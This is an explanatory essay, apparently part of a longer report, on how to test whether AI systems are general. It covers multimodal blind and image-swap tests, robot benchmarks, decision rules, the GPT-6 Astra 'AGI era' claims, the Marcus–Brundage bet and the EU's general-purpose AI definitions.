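With better questions, models can score very low when they aren't given the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered the easiest type of question correctly 40–69% of the time with the image and only 5–9% without it, so most of their correct answers must have depended on the images.

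Another remedy is to delete every question that a model can answer without seeing the image. Asadi and colleagues tested three models this way and deleted any question that at least one got right, which left only 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. On those, GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0% to 67.1%, which put it slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 68.2%.

This method deletes many sound questions along with the faulty ones. If three models each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³). Chance could explain much of the 75% that Asadi and colleagues deleted. To avoid this, a tester could run each model several times and delete only the questions that a model gets right much more often than chance.

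The remaining questions may also be unusually hard, because they include those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. After the deletions, the three models scored between 15% and 23% on MicroVQA, where guessing among five options gives 20%. These scores don't prove that the models can't interpret microscope images. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

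### Swapping the picture

A blind test shows what a model can do without an image, but not whether it uses the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats a comparison of a model's answers with and without the image as only indirect evidence, because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the image.

Swapping the picture for one that changes the right answer gives better evidence. For example, a tester could ask how many cups are on a table, once with a photo of three cups and once with a photo of four. A model that ignores the photos will tend to give the same answer both times, so it can be right at most once. It could score 50% on individual questions, but it scores zero if the tester counts a pair only when both answers are right.

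A swap can also show which part of a picture a model uses. Geirhos notes in the white paper that a network trained to label photos may learn to output "cow" whenever it detects grass. This network would do badly on a blind test, which might suggest that it recognizes cows. Swapping in a photo of a cow on a beach, or of a field without a cow, would show that it relies on the grass.

The same method works for sound. An actor can read "that's just great" sincerely and then sarcastically, and the tester can ask the system each time whether the speaker is pleased. The transcripts are identical, so a chain that passes only the words to its language model can only guess.

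### Asking the same question in two modalities

Testers can ask many questions in more than one form. For example, they might give a system a table of sales figures as text, then as a photo of a printed page, and ask the same question each time. If the system understands both forms equally well, its answers should usually match.

Suppose the results for 100 questions look like this:

| | Right from the photo | Wrong from the photo |
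|---|---|---|
| **Right from the text** | 75 | 15 |
| **Wrong from the text** | 5 | 5 |

The system scored 90% from the text and 80% from the photo, a difference of only 10 points, but the format affected whether it was right on 20 of the questions. It got 15 questions right only from the text. It could evidently do the reasoning for those, so it probably misread the photo. It got another 5 wrong in both formats, and there the reasoning may be at fault.

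Models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so the tester should also ask the text version twice. If 6 answers out of 100 switch between right and wrong across the two text runs, the format accounts for only about 14 of the 20 switches seen between formats.

When a test presents the same question in two kinds of input, both versions have to contain the same information. A written description of a street scene is usually much easier than a photo of it, because the writer has already decided what matters. Tables, sheet music, chess positions and spoken sentences are better material, provided the question doesn't depend on details such as tone of voice.

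### Tasks that need two inputs at once

A system may use pictures well and sound well without combining them. Hendrycks and colleagues assign 2 of the AGI Score's 100 points to working memory across modalities. One of their tasks is the dual n-back test, in which a person follows a series of images and a series of sounds and reports when an image or sound matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. GPT-5 received 1 of the 2 points.

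The dual n-back test is a good test of attention but a poor test of combining inputs, because one program could process the images and another the sounds without exchanging any information.

A better task makes each input useless without the other. For example, an arrow on a screen points left or right while a voice says "follow" or "reverse", and the system has to choose a direction. If all four combinations are equally common, a system that uses only the arrow or only the voice will be right half the time. A score of 95% would show that the system uses both.

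A tester can withhold each input in turn to check whether an existing test requires a system to combine them. If a system correctly answers 80% of questions about videos from the sound alone and 82% with the pictures as well, most of those questions don't require it to combine sound and pictures.

A chain of separate models could pass the arrow task, because a caption and a transcript contain all the information the task requires. That is acceptable if the claim is about what the whole system can do. Tasks that depend on timing are harder for a chain. When someone points at several boxes and says "not that one, this one", a transcript and a list of gestures don't show which box the person means unless they record when each word and gesture occurred.

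Combining several pictures is a related skill, although it involves only one modality. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests whether an AI agent can draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photos of its interior, using 50 apartments. Scores run from 0 for random plans to 1 for perfect ones. Gemini 4 Carbon and the human comparison both scored 0.586, well short of perfect.

### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 could see and hear

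Of the AGI Score's 20 points for sight and hearing, GPT-4 received none and GPT-5 received 10. The table shows where GPT-5 earned them.

| Ability | Example | Points available | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | Describe a picture or spot what is wrong with it | 4 | 2 |
| Visual generation | Draw a diagram of photosynthesis | 3 | 2 |
| Visual reasoning | Recognise a shape after rotating it | 2 | 0 |
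| Spatial scanning | Find the way through a maze | 1 | 0 |
| Speech recognition | Transcribe a talk | 4 | 4 |
| Voice | Hold a natural conversation | 3 | 2 |
| Phonetic coding | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 1 | 0 |
| Rhythm | Repeat a rhythm | 1 | 0 |
| Musical judgement | Say which of two notes is higher | 1 | 0 |

GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for phonetic coding, rhythm or music. A system that first converted speech to text would produce this pattern, since a transcript doesn't preserve rhythm or pitch. The scores alone can't show whether that was the reason.

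The weights also affect the result. Speech recognition and voice account for 7 of the 10 auditory points, so a system could score 70% for hearing even if it can't tell a high note from a low one. These scores describe a 2025 model, so any claim about the hearing of a 2026 system requires a new test.

### Visual tasks that are easy for children

Leading models could answer college-level questions about pictures long before they could do some puzzles that young children find easy. To measure this gap, Chen and colleagues built BabyVision, a test with 388 questions in four groups: noticing small differences, following lines and paths, understanding space, and continuing patterns. They identified basic visual skills from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, then searched the internet for images that could test these skills. They left out images that contained a lot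 of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators then wrote the questions.

In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while adults averaged 94.1%. In a smaller pilot study, the model was about 20% behind six-year-olds. The same family of models had reached 92.8% on MMMU. On puzzles that require tracing a line through a tangle to see what it connects to, Gemini scored 13.2%, GPT-5.2 scored 31.6%, and people scored 89.5%.

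Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack basic visual skills. Part of the problem may be that the models had to answer in words. A child often solves a maze by drawing the route, and a tangled line is awkward to describe in a sentence. Chen and colleagues therefore made a second version with 280 questions, in which image and video generators draw their answers. The generators showed promise, particularly at following lines and noticing differences, but were still unreliable.

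By the middle of 2026, scores on the original puzzles were close to those of adults. *Kimi K3* lists 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3 itself. These models could write and run Python code to enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from January.

Letting a model run code makes a large difference on some visual tests. On ZeroBench, where each model gets five attempts at a question, Claude Fable 5 scored 23% without Python and 46% with it. A tester should allow Python if the claim is about the whole system, but not if it is about the network's own visual ability.

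Models still had weaknesses in basic perception. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of simple visual skills, the highest score *Kimi K3* lists is 59.7%, from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot's model scored 58.5%. An independent test would be better evidence, but Moonshot had little reason to choose questions on which its own model would score so low.

Results are similar on harder professional tasks. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 tasks with scientific images and gives them tools for running code and inspecting the images. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%. Close inspection didn't guarantee a right answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only 1 point more. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page also lists results for Chartography, a test on specialised charts such as survival curves and contour maps. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%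 and GPT-6 Astra 71%.

The models of late 2026 clearly use pictures, and they match people on some tasks, but they still misread a considerable share of the images that professionals work with. The label "multimodal" doesn't show this variation, so a tester should report results for each kind of visual task.

### Controlling a robot

Physical control requires a system to use what it sees while it acts and correct itself when something slips or spills. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, making the winning move on a chessboard, pouring water through a coffee dripper and loading a dishwasher.

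A model practises each task five times. It keeps only the notes and code it has written, then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The test therefore measures learning as well as control, and a model can't succeed just by repeating the same movements.

| Model | Successful attempts out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
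| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at the piano task, at adding numbers on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart. Every model, including Astra, succeeded every time at walking to a goal without disturbing a package. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

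The models could work out a sum and set it on an abacus, but they couldn't reliably do household chores that many ten-year-olds can. In 90 attempts by all the models together, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no robot finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

A simulation also leaves out some of the difficulties of real objects. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models control a real two-armed robot. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

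Systems built for robots no longer have a clear advantage over general ones. DeepMind's Gato could stack blocks in 2022, but only after training on recordings of robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by November 2026, general language models held the top two places in an index of robot control. In the five tests Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system could reliably do 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. "Reliably" here means succeeding in at least four out of five attempts.

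These results weaken LeCun's objection, since a robot's camera supplies the kind of continuous, noisy data he has in mind. They don't remove it, because the models still fail at most real-robot tasks. They also don't show how much of the success depends on sight, since a robot could find a piano key from its notes about where the piano usually stands, or from the positions of its own joints. Covering the camera during some attempts would give a blind baseline for robots, and moving the piano halfway through a melody would show whether the model is still using the camera.

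## Reaching a verdict from the three criteria

Testing a system against the three criteria produces several separate results, but people who ask whether a system is general usually want a yes or a no. Combining the results into a verdict requires a decision rule, and two testers who agree on every score can still reach opposite verdicts if they use different rules.

### Three decision rules

A tester can require a system to pass all three criteria, combine its results into one score, or publish the results as a profile without a verdict. The three invented systems below are scored out of 100, with a pass mark of 60.

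| System | Breadth | Self-learning | Multimodality | Average | Passes on average? | Passes all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only text | 90 | 80 | 0 | 57 | No | No |
| Keeps little of what it learns | 90 | 20 | 90 | 67 | Yes | No |
| Middling at everything | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | Yes | Yes |

The forgetful system ranks above the middling one on the average but fails under the strict rule. A company tracking its progress might prefer the average, because it rises whenever any score improves. Someone about to leave a system alone in an office for a year should care more about the forgetful system's score of 20.

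Requiring all three criteria best fits the plain meaning of "general", since people who call a system general rarely make an exception for an inability to learn. But when the tests are imperfect, this rule can reject systems that meet all three criteria. If each test correctly passes such a system 90% of the time, the system will pass all three only 73% of the time (0.9³), assuming the tests' errors are independent. The rule also disqualifies a system that fails only multimodality, although Hendrycks and colleagues are unusual in requiring several kinds of input at all.

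A profile leaves out the least information, but a buyer, a court or a newspaper still has to turn it into a yes or a no, and will probably use a rule that nobody has written down. A sensible compromise is to publish the profile together with a rule and pass marks chosen before the tests, because a tester who chooses them afterwards can often find a combination that gives the answer they wanted.

### What the AGI Score trades for what

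The AGI Score combines breadth, memory and modality into one number, so its point values determine how much of one can make up for a lack of another. Sight and hearing are two of its ten abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues also divide working memory by modality, which gives modality another 8 points.

| Part of the score that needs sight or hearing | Points available | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 10 | 4 |
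| Auditory processing | 10 | 6 |
| Visual working memory | 4 | 1 |
| Auditory working memory | 2 | 0 |
| Working memory across modalities | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **28** | **12** |

A text-only system that was perfect at everything else could therefore score at most 72%, and actually somewhat less, because some tasks in other categories also require visual or audio input, such as recalling the plot of a film or picking out the angriest of several voices. Long-term memory is worth 10 points, so a system that retained nothing could score 90%.

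These ceilings are hard to reconcile with how we judge people. Helen Keller could have scored no more than 72%, while a system that can't remember the previous day but is otherwise perfect would score 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues hold that a score of 100% signifies AGI, and a system can reach it only by passing everything. Below 100%, strength in any ability can make up for weakness in any other. A developer who wants a higher score next year can gain nearly three times as much from improving sight and hearing as from improving lasting memory. Making the system learn with less help from people would not directly raise the score, because none of the ten abilities covers that.

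### Whether there are really three criteria

Combining three scores makes most sense if they measure three different things, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

A system that learns fast enough would become broad. If one system can do 300 tasks and never learns another, a second that can do 100 but learns a new one every day will catch up in 200 days. If the second also forgets an old skill every other day, it will need 400 days, and if it forgets one every day, it will never catch up. A system's future breadth therefore depends on its present breadth, how fast it learns and how well it retains what it learns. Someone who plans to use a system for ten years has to consider all three, while someone who needs one next week can mostly ignore the last two.

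Breadth can also lead to learning. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas suggested language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much wider abilities. Predicting the next word well requires a lot of knowledge about the world, and users can then ask the model for an open-ended range of things. If that's right, one kind of training produced both breadth and in-context learning. But breadth doesn't always lead to learning, since Gato's 604 tasks did not make it a good learner.

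Multimodality looks even less like a separate property. Reading a chart and noticing that a speaker is being sarcastic are both tasks. If a test of breadth already includes such tasks in sensible proportions, a separate score for modality counts them twice. The AGI Score comes close to doing this, since a system that can't see loses points for both vision and visual working memory.

Modalities are still worth testing separately, because a model can earn points on picture questions without using the pictures, and a breadth score wouldn't reveal this. Multimodality is probably most useful as a check on the breadth test, not as a third requirement. Learning should be a separate requirement, because no list of a system's present skills shows how quickly it will gain the next one.

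Performance is a further dimension that people often confuse with generality. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Many people now use "AGI" to mean something much better than a typical person, so they reject a system for being mediocre when the claim was only that it was general.

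### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

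The AGI Society, a research association, examined both statements a week after the release. Its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

Both had discussed definitions of AGI elsewhere, but those remarks don't help much. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang defined AGI on a podcast in March as the ability to create a $1 billion company. He didn't mention that standard in September, and nobody has yet shown that Astra meets it. Brockman told the technology newsletter Stratechery that people have their own definitions and that AGI is "almost this blurry thing" (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

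Less money now depends on whether a system is called AGI, at least for OpenAI. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced the AGI trigger in OpenAI's contract, and that Brockman described AGI to journalists as more of a spiritual concept. Huang still has an obvious financial interest, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that Huang is wrong.

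The AGI Society compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The table below sorts those results by criterion and adds findings on charts and robots.

| Criterion | Evidence for | Evidence against | Untested in these results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics); 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 41.4% on AutomationBench (office workflows); 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | Where it would rank among skilled adults on most tasks |
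| Learning a new skill | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness | 62.7% with the standard harness | Unfamiliar skills unlike small games |
| Keeping the skill | Carried useful notes through a game | None | Whether it can still play once its record of the game is gone |
| Learning without help | Wrote its own programs to model unfamiliar games | People chose the games and built the harness | How much it would still learn if people withdrew other kinds of help |
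| Several kinds of input | 71% on specialised charts | Succeeded in 19.6% of attempts with a real robot | Combining sight with sound |

The evidence for breadth is strong but uneven. Few people could match Astra at mathematics, yet it scores much lower on tests that resemble ordinary office work. Marcus (2026) expected this pattern in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, predicting that the model would do best where answers are easy to verify and run into trouble with open-ended tasks. The percentages alone can't establish how broad Astra's abilities are, because a score of 41.4% could be better or worse than a typical office worker's.

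The verdict on breadth also depends on how reliable a system has to be. Huxiu reports that Astra's independent working time was 12 hours when the required success rate was 50%, but only 70 minutes when it was 80%. A tester who needed reliable results would therefore judge the system far narrower than one who accepted failure half the time.

The ARC-AGI-3 games provide very good but narrow evidence of learning. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the benchmark measures a specific part of intelligence, and doubted that any single test could ever measure something general. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism doesn't fit the games well, because the adapted harness that ARC Prize used gave the model no hints about the task.

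In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester firmly concluded that AGI exists, using the criteria of self-learning, collaboration and building tools, which it had published in August 2025. It deserves credit for setting out its criteria before applying them. But it concedes that "the learning dies with the run", so a system can pass its self-learning criterion without lasting memory. The bigger problem is that its first stage of AGI only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", so a system could reach that stage without being general in the ordinary sense.

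If a verdict requires passing all the criteria, Astra's generality is unproven. It may well be able to keep a skill for months by using its own notes, but these results don't show that. Hendrycks and colleagues haven't published a single overall score for Astra either. The evidence supports at most a profile of a system that is very capable across many subjects, quick to learn unfamiliar games, less dependable in long office jobs, and poor at controlling a robot.

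Brockman and Huang are right that AGI has arrived if we use a more permissive definition, such as Agüera y Arcas's. But by his standard, it arrived before their announcement, with the language models of several years ago.

### Which system did what

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it, so the discovery should not count as evidence for Astra. The AGI Society warns that abilities shown by several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

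It is easy to mistake the combined breadth of several models for the breadth of one. If each of a company's three models can do a different third of the tasks on a list, the company can truthfully say that its AI does all of them, even though no model does more than a third. A tester can count the three as one system if the company sells them together and software automatically passes each request to the right model. Otherwise, each model needs its own verdict.

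Older results cause a similar problem. The AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for both Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by its design. Astra would probably do at least as well as its predecessors, but that is a prediction rather than a test result.

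Critics can also judge one system by another's failings. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" and described supervising GPT-5.6 for three hours while it moved some playlists from iTunes to Spotify. His experience with that model is weak evidence about Astra, whose main improvements included operating a computer.

### A claim that AGI came earlier

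In February 2026, seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a Nature comment that AGI had been achieved. Unlike Brockman and Huang, they explained what they meant by AGI. Erika Johnson summarises the comment for the university.

They define general intelligence by breadth, meaning abilities in several domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They then look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of one decisive test:

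1. The first tier is about the level of the Turing test: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In their view, leading language models had reached the first two. They don't require the third, because hardly any people reach it.

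Much of the argument is for dropping requirements that individual people don't meet. Nobody knows everything, so a general system doesn't have to either. People have false memories, so making things up doesn't disqualify a model. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so a system doesn't need to be able to move. The argument also includes the claim that autonomy doesn't add to intelligence, which conflicts with Voss and Jovanović's view.

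This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it is less convincing about learning. The four researchers object that industry leaders ask for "instant learning", which is more than we ask of people, but we do expect nearly everyone to remember a lesson the next day.

After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, but he still did well on intelligence tests, and few people would deny that he was generally intelligent. By that standard, a model with frozen weights shouldn't be ruled out as generally intelligent because it can't form such memories. But Molaison couldn't live independently, and he would have struggled in almost any job that required him to keep up with events. His case suggests that someone can be intelligent without forming new lasting memories, but can't do everything people expect of a general system.

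The philosopher Edward Feser answered the comment in an essay, "No, AI does not have human-level intelligence". According to the blog post *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, Feser considers the comment's definition of intelligence inadequate. Other researchers have expressed doubts about current AI in general that also apply to the comment. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the entire internet, and would learn better than people from much less reading. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, found that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and thought it lacked a creative spark.

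Bach's objection is the more serious one for this verdict. Someone who requires only breadth and depth can accept the olympiad medals in the second tier and agree that AGI is here, but a follower of Chollet will want to know how much preparation each medal took.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

According to Forrester, Marcus replied that Huang's post offered "no evidence and no definitions". He pointed to a test he had designed with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI than Marcus.

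Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out a bet on ten tasks, dated December 30, 2024. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. They describe four of the tasks as ones you might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of human ability, apparently in this order:

| Level | Tasks |
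|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| Human limit | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

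Judges will decide each task. Developers can't use ten completely separate systems, but they may adapt a system to a task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in hardware, or in robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely.

Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Falling short of eight would be much weaker evidence that it had not. A system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would have only six successes and would need two more from the last row, which very few people could manage. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the "well-educated adult" standard, but most well-educated adults will never write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks describe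 superintelligence.

The tasks cover breadth well. Following a film requires sight and hearing, and learning a new game tests whether a system can acquire a skill. But no task directly tests whether what a system learns lasts for weeks, so a system with no lasting memory could in principle win Brundage the bet.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof within days, so his statement was soon out of date for the last task. One proof does not meet the bet's standard, however, because a later clarification requires 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also make the game task look achievable, although "almost any new video game" covers far more than small puzzles on a grid.

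### How the European Union draws the line

Regulators have to act before researchers agree on what makes an AI system general. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", which it defines partly as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't include a way to measure either property.

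The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use stand-ins that are easier to check. A European Commission page on the guidelines gives two conditions:

- The developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, to train the model.
- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

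A common way to estimate the computing used in training is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. PPC Land reports an example from the guidelines of a language model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. This method gives 7.5 × 10²² operations, just under the threshold. Another model has only 1 billion weights but is over the threshold because it was trained for much longer, using 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

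This threshold is far too low to indicate AGI. If each of Astra's 100,000 chips performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, OpenAI would have passed it after about 17 minutes of training.

Computing power is a fair proxy for breadth because developers seldom use that much to train a model for a single task. But a very large model that could only transcribe speech would meet both conditions without being general. PPC Land reports that models trained for narrow tasks fall outside the rules even above the threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says only that the guidelines "help identify" a general-purpose model. In doubtful cases, someone still has to look at what the model does.

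The rule treats the three criteria very differently from most definitions of AGI. Learning after release doesn't matter. Modality matters only for output, and one kind is enough, so a text-only model qualifies. These choices make sense for a regulator deciding which companies must document their models and respect copyright, but not for judging whether a machine is as flexible as a person.

Two years before the guidelines, Uuk and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, proposed four approaches that assess ability more directly: how many tasks a system can do, how well it does them, how well it adapts to new ones, and emergence, meaning abilities that appear without specific training. The EU would set a threshold for each. A system that passed any one would count as general purpose, although they recommend considering all four together.

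Counting a system as general if it passes any one approach risks including narrow systems, whereas requiring it to pass all of them risks excluding general ones. If each of the four approaches wrongly included 5% of narrow systems and the errors were unrelated, accepting a pass on any one would include about 19% of them (1 − 0.95⁴). That may be acceptable if missing a dangerous system is worse than burdening a harmless one. But Uuk and colleagues want to keep narrow systems out, so that the rules aren't onerous for people who make simple systems.

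*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that a count of tasks also depends on what you call a use, a problem no threshold can fix. If "social media" is one use, a language model looks very general, but so does a basic encryption program, which is used in even more products. If "predicting the next token" is one use, the same language model has only one. The paper counts the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, but describes this definition as still not fully rigorous. Computing power is a cruder measure, but two people who calculate it should get roughly the same answer.

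A verdict based on the three criteria does not give an announcement of AGI legal force. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US review Brockman cited is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release. A developer's duties under the EU rules would be the same whether or not it called its model AGI.

### Judging the definition along with the system

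A claim of AGI rests on a set of results and a definition, but people usually examine only the results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a two-part framework for examining the definition. The first part is a set of five criteria for grading how well a definition could settle a public dispute. The second is an audit of who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may change it.

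Aguilera Briones tried the framework on a typical claim: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Supported |
| Levels of capability, as in *Levels of AGI* | Not supported |
| A psychological profile, as in the AGI Score | Not supported |
| Efficiency at learning new skills, as in Chollet's work | Not supported |
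| Economic value | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers |
| Nothing, because AGI is not a usable concept | No verdict |

The claim uses the demanding phrase "well-educated adult" from the psychological definition but relies on counting tasks, a more permissive method. It also doesn't specify which adults, what help they may have, or which tasks. Anyone judging a claim can ask for these details before looking at the scores.

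The evidence was from 2024 and 2025, so Astra's game results could now weaken the "not supported" verdict on learning, though ARC Prize hasn't called Astra an AGI. One person also chose the definitions, designed the framework and did the scoring. Until other people apply the framework and get similar results, it is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

The audit is still useful for judging Huang's post. It shows that the person declaring AGI sells the hardware, named no one to certify the result and gave outsiders nothing to verify. Huang also used a definition in March that was missing in September. An independent body could find that Astra is an AGI, but it would have to do the work the post left out.

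### Whether to keep AGI as a goal

Some researchers would rather not ask whether a system is general. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that the AI research community should not treat AGI as its main goal, because the idea of AGI makes it harder to choose good goals. They describe six traps, including an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when researchers use the promise of a general system to put off deciding what it is for, how to test it and whom it should serve.

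The other traps are doing bad science based on vague hypotheses, treating choices about values as purely technical, adopting goals because of luck or incentives, and excluding people with other expertise. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want goals to be more specific, several goals to be pursued at once, and more disciplines to be involved in choosing them.

Hanna and Bender (2025) go further in *The Myth of AGI*, arguing that definitions mostly suit the economic interests of organisations trying to build AGI or the beliefs of fringe movements, and that the promise of endless abundance helps technology executives avoid accountability. Huang's changing definitions fit the first charge fairly well. The second doesn't fit everyone, since the Nature comment criticises industry leaders for confusing intelligence with profit.

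Researchers can pursue breadth without making AGI the goal. The best argument for that goal is that breadth is useful. A system that can handle an unplanned task saves someone from building a new one, and a goal that named every task in advance would miss this. But a specific goal can also test breadth and lasting learning, such as "Do 80% of these 200 office tasks as well as a trained clerk, then learn 20 new ones and still do them a month later." A team that failed could find out why, which is hard to do with "reach AGI".
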